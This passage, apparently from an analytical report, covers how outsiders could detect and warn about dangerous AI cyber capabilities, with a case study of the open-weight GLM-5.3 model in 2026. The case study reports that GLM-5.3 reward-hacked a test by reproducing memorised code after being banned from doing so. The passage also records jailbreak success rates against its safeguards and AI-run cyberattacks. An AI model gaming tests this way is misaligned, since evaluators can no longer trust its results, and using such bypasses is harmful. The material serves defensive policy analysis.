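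It matters whether the model was closed or open-weight, because the developer of a closed model can shut down the attacker's account. The best evidence of which model was used comes from attackers' mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which the security team Unit 42 identified DeepSeek and a harness called Hermes Agent from files the attacker had accidentally exposed. Identifying the model still doesn't show who could stop the attacker, because the attacker might run DeepSeek's weights privately or pay a hosting company for access.

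Pasquini and colleagues built decoys to identify the model behind an attack. The decoys offer something an attacker wants, such as false passwords, but first require the agent to name its model or write a short explanation of a change. Models differ in wording and in the details they include, so the researchers compared the text with samples from known models. Other traps identify the harness, for example by delaying a reply to see how long the software waits.

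The system picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90 per cent of the time, and the right harness from four in 92 per cent of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the stated names became useless for identifying them, but their writing still helped.

A 90 per cent success rate can still mislead when a model is rare. Suppose attackers use a new model in one attack out of 100, and the system's errors are spread evenly over the other 14 candidates. In 100 attacks, the system would correctly identify the new model 0.9 times on average and wrongly name it 0.7 times, so a single sighting would be right only 56 per cent of the time. Several sightings from unrelated attacks would be much better evidence. The writing test always picks the closest match among its candidates, so it would misidentify an unfamiliar derivative as one of them.

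### More attacks or more looking?

A rise in reports can have several causes:

reports = attacks × share noticed × share reported × reports per attack

The fivefold jump in Japan's daily rate from September to October could reflect a much smaller rise in attacks. If companies noticed twice as large a share of attacks, and each attack produced one and a half times as many reports, attacks would have risen only about 1.7-fold (5.1 ÷ 3). These assumptions are invented, but the regulator's notes make the increase in reports per attack plausible. When a company stores customers' data for other businesses, it and its clients may each report the same event. The table also counts reports by the month they arrived, so some attacks reported in October may have happened earlier.

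News coverage can increase the share of AI attacks that people notice. After the FBI published its list of signs, investigators could search old logs for ARTEX and find attacks they had attributed to ordinary scripts. The number of known AI attacks would then rise even if attackers had done nothing new.

Public attention also leads people to blame attacks for other failures. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, writes that American officials attributed most of the widespread outages in November to technical faults. Johnson says the rush to install fixes for flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of these outages. Outages are therefore a bad measure of attacks, because defenders who fix their systems quickly may cause more outages.

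A watcher can separate some of these causes by comparing reports of attacks with figures that AI shouldn't affect. If a regulator also counts data lost through misdirected letters or stolen laptops, and those reports rise as fast as reports of hacking, people are probably just reporting more. Decoys also help, because they don't depend on a victim noticing an attack or deciding to report it, as long as their owners keep the set-up and counting rules the same. A real increase in attacks is likely, since British, Japanese and American bodies and several companies all described one, but its size and AI's share of it remain uncertain.

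### Can ordinary security contain the threat?

Many security specialists think AI hacking can be managed. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 17 September 2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne says that AI hacking is a serious problem but that people are using it as an excuse for poorly reasoned predictions of doom. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, recommends monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour, all established practices.

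Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), criticised a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin said the chief executive didn't explain how the swarm would break in, survive or escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, added that Anthropic's best models need machines that exist almost only in data centres, so the models couldn't copy themselves and run freely elsewhere.

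Tait's argument is strong for the largest closed models but doesn't cover everything small actors can run. Researchers have built a self-spreading agent around a model that fits on one graphics card, though only in an isolated network.

The autumn attacks partly support the optimists. The NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that current frameworks are noisy enough to detect easily. But the attacks succeeded because many organisations hadn't followed that practice, and a warning can't make thousands of them do so within a few months.

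Faster attacks also require faster responses. A team that approves responses at a morning meeting would be too late to stop an attacker who gains control in three hours. The FBI wants basic steps, such as disabling a stolen password, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards. The NCSC's David Chismon thinks defences run entirely by AI aren't yet mature enough to rely on, so for now attackers can use agents more freely than defenders can.

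### Counts that could give earlier warning

Some of these records could give early warning if people collected them regularly. A good candidate is the number of days between a software maker releasing a fix and someone first using the flaw against a real system or decoy. Attackers can find the flaw by studying the fix, and capable models make this faster. For PHP2Shell, the gap was at most five days. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says that word of the flaws had leaked early, so some attackers may have had a head start.

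An average of these times can be misleading because it leaves out flaws that attackers haven't used yet. In December, for example, the average for flaws fixed in November includes only times of less than about two months and omits flaws that attackers will first use in March. Recent flaws will therefore always seem to attract attacks faster than old ones. It is safer to record the share of all fixed flaws that attackers use within seven days and compare it from month to month.

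The number of flaws that software makers fix is an even earlier sign. Before the attacks increased, The Record reported that the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovered hidden flaws. By November, the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. In an older forecast, the NCSC had also expected AI tools to increase attacks on unpatched systems by 2027. But the number of fixes also rises when defenders do their job well. It indicated what models could do but not which systems were in danger, because the autumn's attackers used known weaknesses rather than newly found ones.

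The share of decoy attacks that come from agents would be useful if several groups ran the same decoys for years. Using methods like those of Pasquini and colleagues, these groups could also record how long after release an open-weight model first appears in an attack. This measured delay would replace the assumption that misuse begins on release day.

The NCSC warned that future frameworks may be harder to detect. If break-ins keep rising while security teams detect fewer agents, attackers have probably learned to hide the agents, so the drop in detections should increase concern.

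## Deciding whether a signal is real and whom to tell

Suppose a forum user claims that a fine-tuned model, small enough to run on a home computer, can break into a widely used backup program without human help. The post has a screenshot and a download link. A watcher can't investigate every such claim in depth, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort.

### From claim to decision

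The watcher first checks that there is something to test, saves the post, downloads the file and records its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that everyone later tests the same version. The watcher also asks the poster for complete logs, including failed attempts, and for an account of any human help. If the poster has only a screenshot, the watcher can put off investigating the claim.

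Somebody with no stake in the result then tries to reproduce it on an isolated network, using flaws that the model can't have seen in training. The tester should decide beforehand what counts as a pass and how many attempts to make. If the model succeeds one time in ten on average, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten attempts will all fail, but only a 4 per cent chance that thirty will.

The tester next checks whether the model adds anything by giving the same tasks, tools and budget to the parent model with its refusals removed, and to the best free alternative. If these do as well as the derivative, the derivative isn't a new danger, though the parent may be more capable than people had realised. Tse and colleagues say that most current evaluations don't make this comparison systematically.

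The cost and skill required determine how many people could use the result. To measure both, the tester can ask a programmer with no security background to try to follow the poster's instructions, and record the hours, the hardware and the cost per success. An attack that works only with a specialist's constant help is a much smaller threat than one a beginner can repeat in an afternoon.

Private watchers can't safely or legally check every claim. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal drawing on interviews with 66 experts, points out that the only way to confirm a design for a controlled substance may be to make the substance, which is a crime. Someone whose questions lead a model to work out nuclear secrets could also face prosecution. In such cases the watcher should stop at the first step and pass the claim to a government body that can lawfully continue.

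To make the decision, the proposal recommends adapting a system that the cybersecurity agency CISA uses for software flaws. CISA sorts flaws into levels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act", based on how easily attackers could use them and how much harm could follow. People need to agree on what the ratings mean, since one agency might take "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

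### How much each test should change your mind

A test result is informative if real claims pass the test much more often than false ones do:

odds after the test = odds before × (share of real claims that pass / share of false claims that pass)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of claims like the forum post are real. A reproduction test passes 80 per cent of real claims and 5 per cent of false ones, perhaps because some testers use tasks the model has seen. Out of 1,000 claims, 40 of the 50 real ones and about 48 of the 950 false ones pass. A claim that passes therefore has about a 46 per cent chance of being real.

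A second, independent test that real claims are ten times likelier to pass raises the chance to about 89 per cent:

| Stage | Odds that the claim is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.053 | 5% |
| After passing the first test | 0.053 × 16 = 0.84 | 46% |
| After passing both tests | 0.84 × 10 = 8.4 | 89% |

If the claim fails the first test, its chance of being real drops to about 1 per cent.

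The result depends heavily on the starting probability, which is the share of such claims that are real. If that share were 1 per cent, passing both tests would raise the probability to only 62 per cent. The best source for this share is a dated record of past claims, including the false ones.

The second test counts fully only if it could catch mistakes that the first one missed. Suppose the model passed the first test because the answers had leaked into its training data. It will pass again at a second laboratory using the same tasks, so the probability should stay close to 46 per cent. New tasks, a different tester and a separately built set-up would make the second result much more informative.

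News reports have the same problem, because twenty articles about one forum post are still one piece of evidence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated nearly 100 reports about mobile biological weapons factories from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. For each new report, a watcher should find out who first observed the event and whether one mistake could explain all the reports.

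### Acting before you are certain

Waiting for 89 per cent certainty can be a mistake when the possible loss is large. Acting is worthwhile on average if

probability that the claim is real > cost of acting / loss that acting would avoid

Suppose an emergency fix would cost a software maker $1 million to prepare. If the fix would avoid a $2 million loss, the company should act only if the claim is more likely true than false. For a $20 million loss, the required probability falls to 5 per cent, so the company should start before anyone has tested the claim. For a $1 billion loss, it is 0.1 per cent.

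The rule becomes unreliable at very low probabilities, because nobody can tell a 0.1 per cent chance from a 0.01 per cent chance based on a forum post. The rule would then justify almost any response to a frightening enough story. The best responses to weak evidence are easy and reversible. A private note to the software maker takes little effort, and a hosting site can hide a file for a week and then restore it.

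False alarms also make people less willing to respond to the next warning. If each one made a recipient 5 per cent less likely to respond, twenty would reduce the chance of a response to about 36 per cent of its original level (0.95²⁰). In spring 1973 Israel partly mobilised against an Egyptian attack that didn't come. That autumn its leaders discounted similar signs until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

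Correct warnings can also go unheeded. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter showed that American officials had received many accurate signs of a Japanese attack, mixed in with many irrelevant and contradictory ones. Reporting everything can therefore make a warning system worse. According to the coordinated disclosure proposal, companies that fear penalties for silence may report too much and overwhelm the people who read the reports.

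### Who can use a warning

Cynthia Grabo, a long-serving American warning analyst, argued in *Anticipating Surprise* that a warning is useless until it reaches someone who can act on it. For AI, whom to tell depends on what needs to happen next.

| Recipient | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the affected software | Fix the flaw and tell customers | Many customers install fixes late |
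| DNA synthesis company | Improve its screening and refuse suspicious orders | It sees only its own orders |
| Model's developer | Close accounts on a hosted model, retest the parent, change the next release | It can't recall published weights |
| Hosting site | Stop downloads of a derivative and look for copies | Copies survive elsewhere |
| National AI institute | Reproduce the result and test similar models | It usually can't order anyone to act |
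| Cyber agency | Alert thousands of organisations at once | Many won't follow the advice |

The software maker should hear about the backup program claim first, because a fix protects customers whichever model an attacker uses. The national institute should hear next, because it can find out whether other models have the same ability. If the derivative's parent has it, removing only the derivative achieves little.

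A developer can also make a dangerous model obsolete sooner by publishing a safer replacement, according to the UK AI Security Institute. This should work well with ordinary users, who want the newest version, but an attacker has good reason to keep the old one.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

A hobbyist who discovers something alarming may not know any of these organisations. The coordinated disclosure proposal would solve this with a central office, preferably inside the US government. "Finders" would report to the office, which would pass the serious ones to "defenders" such as government agencies, AI companies and synthesis firms. Software security already works in a similar way.

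In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, academic researchers use fine-tuning and a scaffold to show that a new biological design tool could help someone design viruses. The office alerts a group of health and defence agencies, and a defence laboratory checks the result. The agencies then work with synthesis companies on better screening. In this scenario, many more people could have a similar tool within 6 to 12 months, so the early report gives the agencies time to prepare.

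By the proposal's estimate, 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, enough for sorting and follow-up calls but not for many laboratory trials.

The plan fits frontier labs better than small actors. It assumes most early reports would come from five to ten leading companies, though it notes that scaffolds and cheaper training may later make it necessary to include more sources. To avoid overload, the office could prioritize reports from evaluators it already trusts. Reports from unknown hobbyists would then be handled last, yet hobbyists and historians were the first to notice the jump in codebreaking.

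Reports would also leave out fine-tuning methods, which companies treat as trade secrets. That omission makes sense when a lab reports on its own model, but testers who hear about an unpublished derivative may need the method to reproduce the result.

The proposal has since lost part of its legal basis, because it built on reporting rules in the 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

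### Who watches already

Britain's AISI has tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023. It doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. For its July 2026 study of open-weight models, it chose the two that seemed most likely to lead in cyberattack when they came out. This is sensible with limited staff, but it would miss an average model that somebody had fine-tuned into a very good attack tool.

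CAISI does similar work in the United States. It evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month the model was released. According to The Decoder, it has also been comparing the cyber skills of American and Chinese models since early 2025. In May 2026, Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that those three companies had renegotiated agreements that let CAISI test their models before release, including in classified settings.

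CAISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements, which focus on national security risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a government review period before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to require licences or permits.

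Even a power to order a model's withdrawal would work mainly for closed models, which their developers could switch off.

Concordia AI runs the broadest public monitor of the three but has no legal powers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, its platform uses benchmarks to track cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading developers. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk scores had risen over the past year by between 17 per cent (chemistry) and 50 per cent (loss of control). The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Concordia launched a second version in July 2026.

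The platform's combined risk score can mislead people who are watching open-weight models. The GPT and Claude families consistently score as low-risk although they are among the most capable, so the score evidently weights safeguards heavily. That is reasonable for hosted models, but for open-weight models the platform's separate capability score is a better guide to the danger.

All three organisations mainly follow releases by known developers, so they could easily miss a fine-tune from an unknown account or a new scaffold around an old model.

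### Watching through indirect signs

Tse and colleagues suggest three ways for developers to learn about misuse they can't observe directly. Developers can study abuse of similar closed models. If criminals keep asking a hosted model to write a certain kind of fraudulent message, others are probably asking open-weight models for the same thing. Developers can also examine the derivatives people publish, and share warnings and incident response plans with other companies.

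According to the framework, these methods "do not close the visibility gap", though they can reveal some kinds of misuse. A developer might learn that people use open-weight models for fraud, but not how many do or whether the number is rising. The methods would also miss a skilled group that uses a private model for something nobody has tried on a hosted service.

Hosting sites could help by building in tools that trace a model's ancestry. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle to wider use of these tools is getting distribution platforms to adopt them, rather than the technology.

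### Should a watcher go public?

Announcing a capability helps defenders prepare, but attackers also learn that an attack is possible and where to look. According to the coordinated disclosure proposal, defenders gain time only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a system that has it. Anyone can get a model whose weights are public, so defenders then have only until attackers notice what it can do, which may not be long if the model is popular.

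Suppose attackers would discover the flaw in the backup program on their own after 60 days, but would exploit it within 10 days of an announcement. The software maker needs 30 days to get a fix onto most machines. An immediate announcement leaves customers exposed to attack for 20 days. A private warning lets the maker protect most of them before attackers learn of the flaw, provided the maker can install the fix without explaining it.

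A warning about a software flaw often can't stay secret, because customers have to install the fix themselves and won't hurry unless they know why. Word can also leak, as it did with the PHP flaws in October. A private warning should therefore come with a deadline, after which the finder will publish even if the fix isn't ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days. The coordinated disclosure proposal noted in 2024 that nobody had set comparable deadlines for dangerous AI capabilities.

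The finder also has to choose what to publish. Customers need to know which product is at risk, how serious the danger is and what to do about it, but they don't need the prompts, the training recipe or a link to the model. The finder should share those details privately with at least one outside group of independent experts who can check the claim, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the finder's word alone.

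If attackers are already using the capability, the finder should publish protective advice at once, because silence mainly keeps victims uninformed. The case for delay is strongest in biology, where a fix may take years and a detailed announcement could give someone the idea of an attack.

### The cost of watching hobbyists

Most people who modify models mean no harm, but their work can look just like an attacker's. Tse and colleagues count realistic safety testing among the benefits of open weights, because testers can use the same public tools as an attacker. A student who publishes an uncensored model for a study of refusals leaves the same traces as someone who wants to sell it to criminals.

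Misjudging a person does more damage than misjudging a file. In the example above, a claim that has passed one test is still more likely false than true, and even a real result wouldn't show that its maker intended harm. A watcher who named uploaders at that stage could ruin the reputations of people who had done nothing worse than exaggerate.

Heavy surveillance would also drive away some of the watchers' best sources. If hobbyists expect an investigation whenever they publish something surprising, they will post less or move to private groups. The coordinated disclosure proposal lists fear of legal trouble and the lack of an obvious place to report as reasons people keep quiet.

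A monitor can avoid much of this harm by studying published files and services and leaving private conversations alone. It can ask the maker for an explanation before contacting anyone else, unless people are in immediate danger. Under the proposal, the central office would, where possible, not share the personal details of people involved in testing. A monitor should also delete a person's details once it has cleared them. With these limits, it will miss some private projects, but reading everyone's messages to find a few would be out of proportion to the evidence so far.

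### Would the money be better spent on defences?

Some security specialists think it is too late to keep dangerous cyber capabilities away from attackers. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren agrees with their reasoning in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), because free open-weight models have come so close to the best closed ones. On this view, a hospital should spend its money on updates and backups whether or not a particular rumour is true.

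The argument is strong for cyberattacks, since the autumn's attackers mostly used known weaknesses that good security would have covered. It is weaker in biology. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that developing a vaccine against a deliberately released pathogen would take a long time even with AI's help, and many people would die first.

Warnings can also show where defences are most urgently needed. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for stronger security at critical infrastructure and stricter screening of DNA orders. They also want specialist bodies, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to exchange information with AI institutes. The specialists would tell the institutes' testers which abilities matter and learn from them which of these abilities models had gained.

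A warning service can be worth its cost even if it rarely succeeds. A service that costs $8 million a year and has a 5 per cent chance each year of producing one warning that matters pays for itself if that warning prevents more than $160 million in losses. A large cyberattack can cost more than that, and a pandemic would cost far more. But a warning prevents losses only if somebody can act on it, so a government that funded monitoring but left its hospitals' computers unpatched would get little for its money.

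## GLM-5.3 from April to November 2026 as a worked case

In April 2026, only organisations that Anthropic had selected could use an AI model able to build advanced software exploits by itself. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its user doesn't want, such as handing over files. By the end of August, anyone could download a model with this ability, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, for free.

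This case shows how a capability that one frontier lab had restricted reached hobbyists and criminals within five months, and what an outsider could have known on each date. It can't show how a hobbyist might develop a dangerous capability alone, because Z.AI is a large, established company. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates the company's founding to 2019 and the first GLM model to 2021, and in July CAISI put its market value at about $65 billion.

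### April to July: a restricted model and a forecast

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company withheld the model from commercial release and started Project Glasswing to give selected defenders access. The announcement made it known that the capability existed, and Anthropic warned that it would soon spread, but nobody could tell which developer would have it next.

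Z.AI became a likely candidate on 25 June, when Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* that the company's chief executive had told Elon Musk a GLM model would be "Mythos-class" before the first quarter of 2027. Such a forecast is partly advertising, but a developer also knows what it is training. This one turned out too cautious, because Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 50 days later.

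On the same day, Axios described two security firms' tests of the company's existing model, GLM-5.2, and discussion of it on Russian-language hacker forums. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model was good at developing custom exploits and had solved three multi-step exploitation tasks. But in UK AISI and CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored only 24 per cent on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, far below the best American models. Attackers' interest in GLM-5.2 was a real warning sign, but the model couldn't yet do what Mythos Preview could.

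### August: two weeks' notice

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks, it completed 105 within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was still well ahead, with 78.0 per cent on ExploitBench and 181 ExploitGym tasks, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

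In the model card, Z.AI calls the new skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.AI must therefore have expected some improvement, even if the size of the gain was a surprise. Anyone watching only for a new base model or a very large training run would have had no warning.

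GLM-5.3 improved much less at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws, up from 77.2. Even a high score doesn't mean that a model will find many new ones. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that in the paper introducing CyberGym, people checked 759 program crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

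A watcher could quickly check Z.AI's figures on the day of the announcement. The card gave 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, and the British and American institutes had published 24 and 32 per cent for the same models three weeks earlier. The match showed that Z.AI was using the same scale, but it was only mildly reassuring because Z.AI might have copied the two numbers.

Z.AI said it would spend the two weeks assessing the model's security and strengthening its safeguards. It planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners evaluated the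 model during the delay. But Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were open.

### September and October: outsiders test the model

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about 20 days after the weights came out. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

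On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). The paper reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent), compared with 56 (13.7 per cent) for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. On this task, a free model had roughly caught up with one Anthropic had withheld in April.

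Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques didn't work on Claude models with their safeguards on. This matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company, since anyone running the weights privately can get around the safeguards anyway.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It competes with Z.AI, sells the models it used for comparison, and has reason to defend its decision to restrict Mythos. It also designed the safeguard tests. But CAISI, which sells no models, had already reached a similar view of GLM-5.3's ability, and Anthropic does little to promote Mythos by reporting that a free rival nearly matches it.

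Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion because of a fault in its set-up. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, below the 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The institute then checked the logs and found that the model had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it had written for them earned no points.

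The institute changed three settings that control how the harness handles the model's reasoning and ran both GLM models again. GLM-5.3 now averaged 8.34 points, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. The institute doesn't know which setting made the difference. Someone who had seen only the first result would have thought GLM-5.3 was less dangerous than GLM-5.2.

Official findings can also go out of date quickly. On 2 October the institute reported that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based that conclusion on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had by then been available to download for about five weeks. It published the corrected finding on 30 October.

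### How GLM-5.3 cheated

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, asked GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the tests weren't identical.

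*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a different set of tests, in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 used code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version to see what has changed. This broke no rule, but it meant the test partly measured memory.

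Irregular then explicitly banned the model from writing out remembered code. GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers, so a tester who looked only at the answers would have recorded a success. The researchers call this behavior reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards by breaking a rule the test depends on.

Memory may also have helped GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, because all of the software flaws used in the benchmark are public. The Japanese institute couldn't tell whether the model had worked out its exploits during the test or learned about them beforehand.

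### One model, five percentages

Testers have published very different ExploitBench figures for GLM-5.3, mainly because they measured different things. For each of the benchmark's 41 Chrome flaws, a program runs the model's exploit and awards up to 16 points for what the exploit achieves. An exploit earns all 16 only if it lets the attacker run any code they choose, so the average includes a lot of credit for partial success.

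| Tester | Result for GLM-5.3 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | 54.4% | Average points, combining everything the model achieved in three rounds |
| CAISI | About 61% | Average points, taking the best of three attempts at each flaw |
| Japan's institute | 52.1% | Average points from one attempt at each flaw |
| Japan's institute | 8 of 41 flaws (20%) | Flaws on which the model reached the most serious level |
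| Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | Attempts that ended in a working exploit |

The same performance can produce different scores depending on how it is measured. Suppose a model tries to exploit four flaws, twice each, and each flaw is worth up to 16 points. Its best results on the four are 16, 8, 8 and 0 points, and it earns the 16 on only one of its two tries. It has earned 50 per cent of the available points (32 ÷ 64), fully exploited 25 per cent of the flaws, and fully succeeded in 12.5 per cent of its attempts.

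This also explains why GLM-5.3 looks far behind Mythos 5 in Z.AI's figures and level with Mythos Preview in Anthropic's. The two comparisons use different Claude models and different measures. Scores are comparable only when the same tester used the same method for both models. By that standard, the improvement over GLM-5.2 is solid. GLM-5.3 scored 2.2 times as high in Z.AI's test and 2.5 times as high in the Japanese one.

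The benchmark runs only one part of Chrome, without a real browser's other protections, so even a full score doesn't mean that a model can take over someone's computer.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Epoch AI came much closer to testing a real attack in an experiment it published on 29 October. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the results. To imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, the researchers asked GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited it with an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

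The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12.

The attacks relied on the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing a fix in its code and users receiving it. Against the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks should now be harder, so six out of six may overstate the model's chances against later versions.

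Epoch spent around $100,000 trying to attack Chrome with GLM-5.3 and failed. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure shows that $1,000 is the price of attacking one browser under particular conditions, and is a poor guide to the cost of attacking other targets.

None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.AI, refused the work, and it triggered none of their safeguards. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved just as a real attacker would. This is a reason to doubt that hosting companies will spot misuse.

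### What it would cost a small actor

The $1,000 figure leaves out the cost of getting to the point where each attack was cheap. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and the building of a realistic offline environment. The six successful attacks account for about $6,000 of that, so the preparation cost at least $94,000. Spread over n versions of Firefox, the average is

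cost per version = $1,000 + $94,000 / n

This comes to about $16,700 for six versions and $2,800 for 52, about a year of weekly updates. The formula covers only computing costs, not the time of Epoch's skilled staff. But some of the money went toward making the experiment realistic and fair, which wouldn't concern a criminal.

The first group to attempt this would therefore probably need tens of thousands of dollars and some expertise. Later groups could pay close to $1,000 if the first one sold or published its set-up, so a working set-up offered for sale is a more important warning sign than another copy of the model. Some attackers may pay even less, since the Japanese institute cites reports of criminals running open-weight models on hijacked cloud accounts.

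An attacker would also have to keep paying for new exploits, because Firefox now updates every week. An exploit that takes two days to build works for about five more days, and building one every week for a year would cost $52,000 in computing. The attacker would still have to get people to visit the page and then make money from what it collects. A well-funded criminal group could manage all this, but most hobbyists could not.

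Few people can run GLM-5.3 at home, since its 753 billion weights would fill twelve 32-gigabyte graphics cards even at 4 bits per weight. Its Hugging Face page has listed 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and only three fine-tunes. Epoch got its results without changing the model, so the small number of fine-tunes isn't reassuring.

### The intervals

The exact release date of the weights is uncertain, so the table uses 28 August, two weeks after the announcement.

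| Date in 2026 | Step | What it revealed, and to whom | Days since previous step | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | The capability exists; everyone could read this, but only selected organisations could test it | – | 0 |
| 25 June | Press reports the forecast by Z.AI's chief executive | Who might be next; anyone following the company | 79 | 79 |
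| 14 August | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3 | Scores and an approximate release date; everyone, with access for vetted partners | 50 | 129 |
| About 28 August | Z.AI publishes the weights | The model itself; everyone | 14 | 143 |
| 17 September | CAISI's assessment | Confirmation from a government body; everyone | 20 | 163 |
| 29 September | Anthropic's assessment | Rough parity with Mythos Preview on one task; everyone | 12 | 175 |
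| 29 October | Epoch AI's experiment; Reuters reports Irregular's tests | A nearly realistic attack and its price; everyone | 30 | 205 |
| 24 November | British warning about AI-assisted attacks | Attackers are using cheap open models; everyone | 26 | 231 |

The capability went from a restricted model to a free download in 143 days, or 4.7 months. That is slightly longer than CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's four-month average for general ability, and within the 4 to 7 months AISI measured for cyber skills. Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, but on an index that combines many kinds of cyber test. The model may have caught up faster in writing browser exploits than in cyberattack as a whole.

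AISI's older estimate of 6 to 10 months, its range for most of 2025, would have put a free equivalent of Mythos Preview between early October and early February. A defender who had prepared for the earliest of those dates would have been about 40 days late.

GLM-5.3 may have contributed to the rise in attacks listed in the last row, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did. The NCSC dated the rise to September, just after Z.AI published the weights, but it didn't name the model. The attackers also had little need for new browser exploits.

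### Was the release a disaster?

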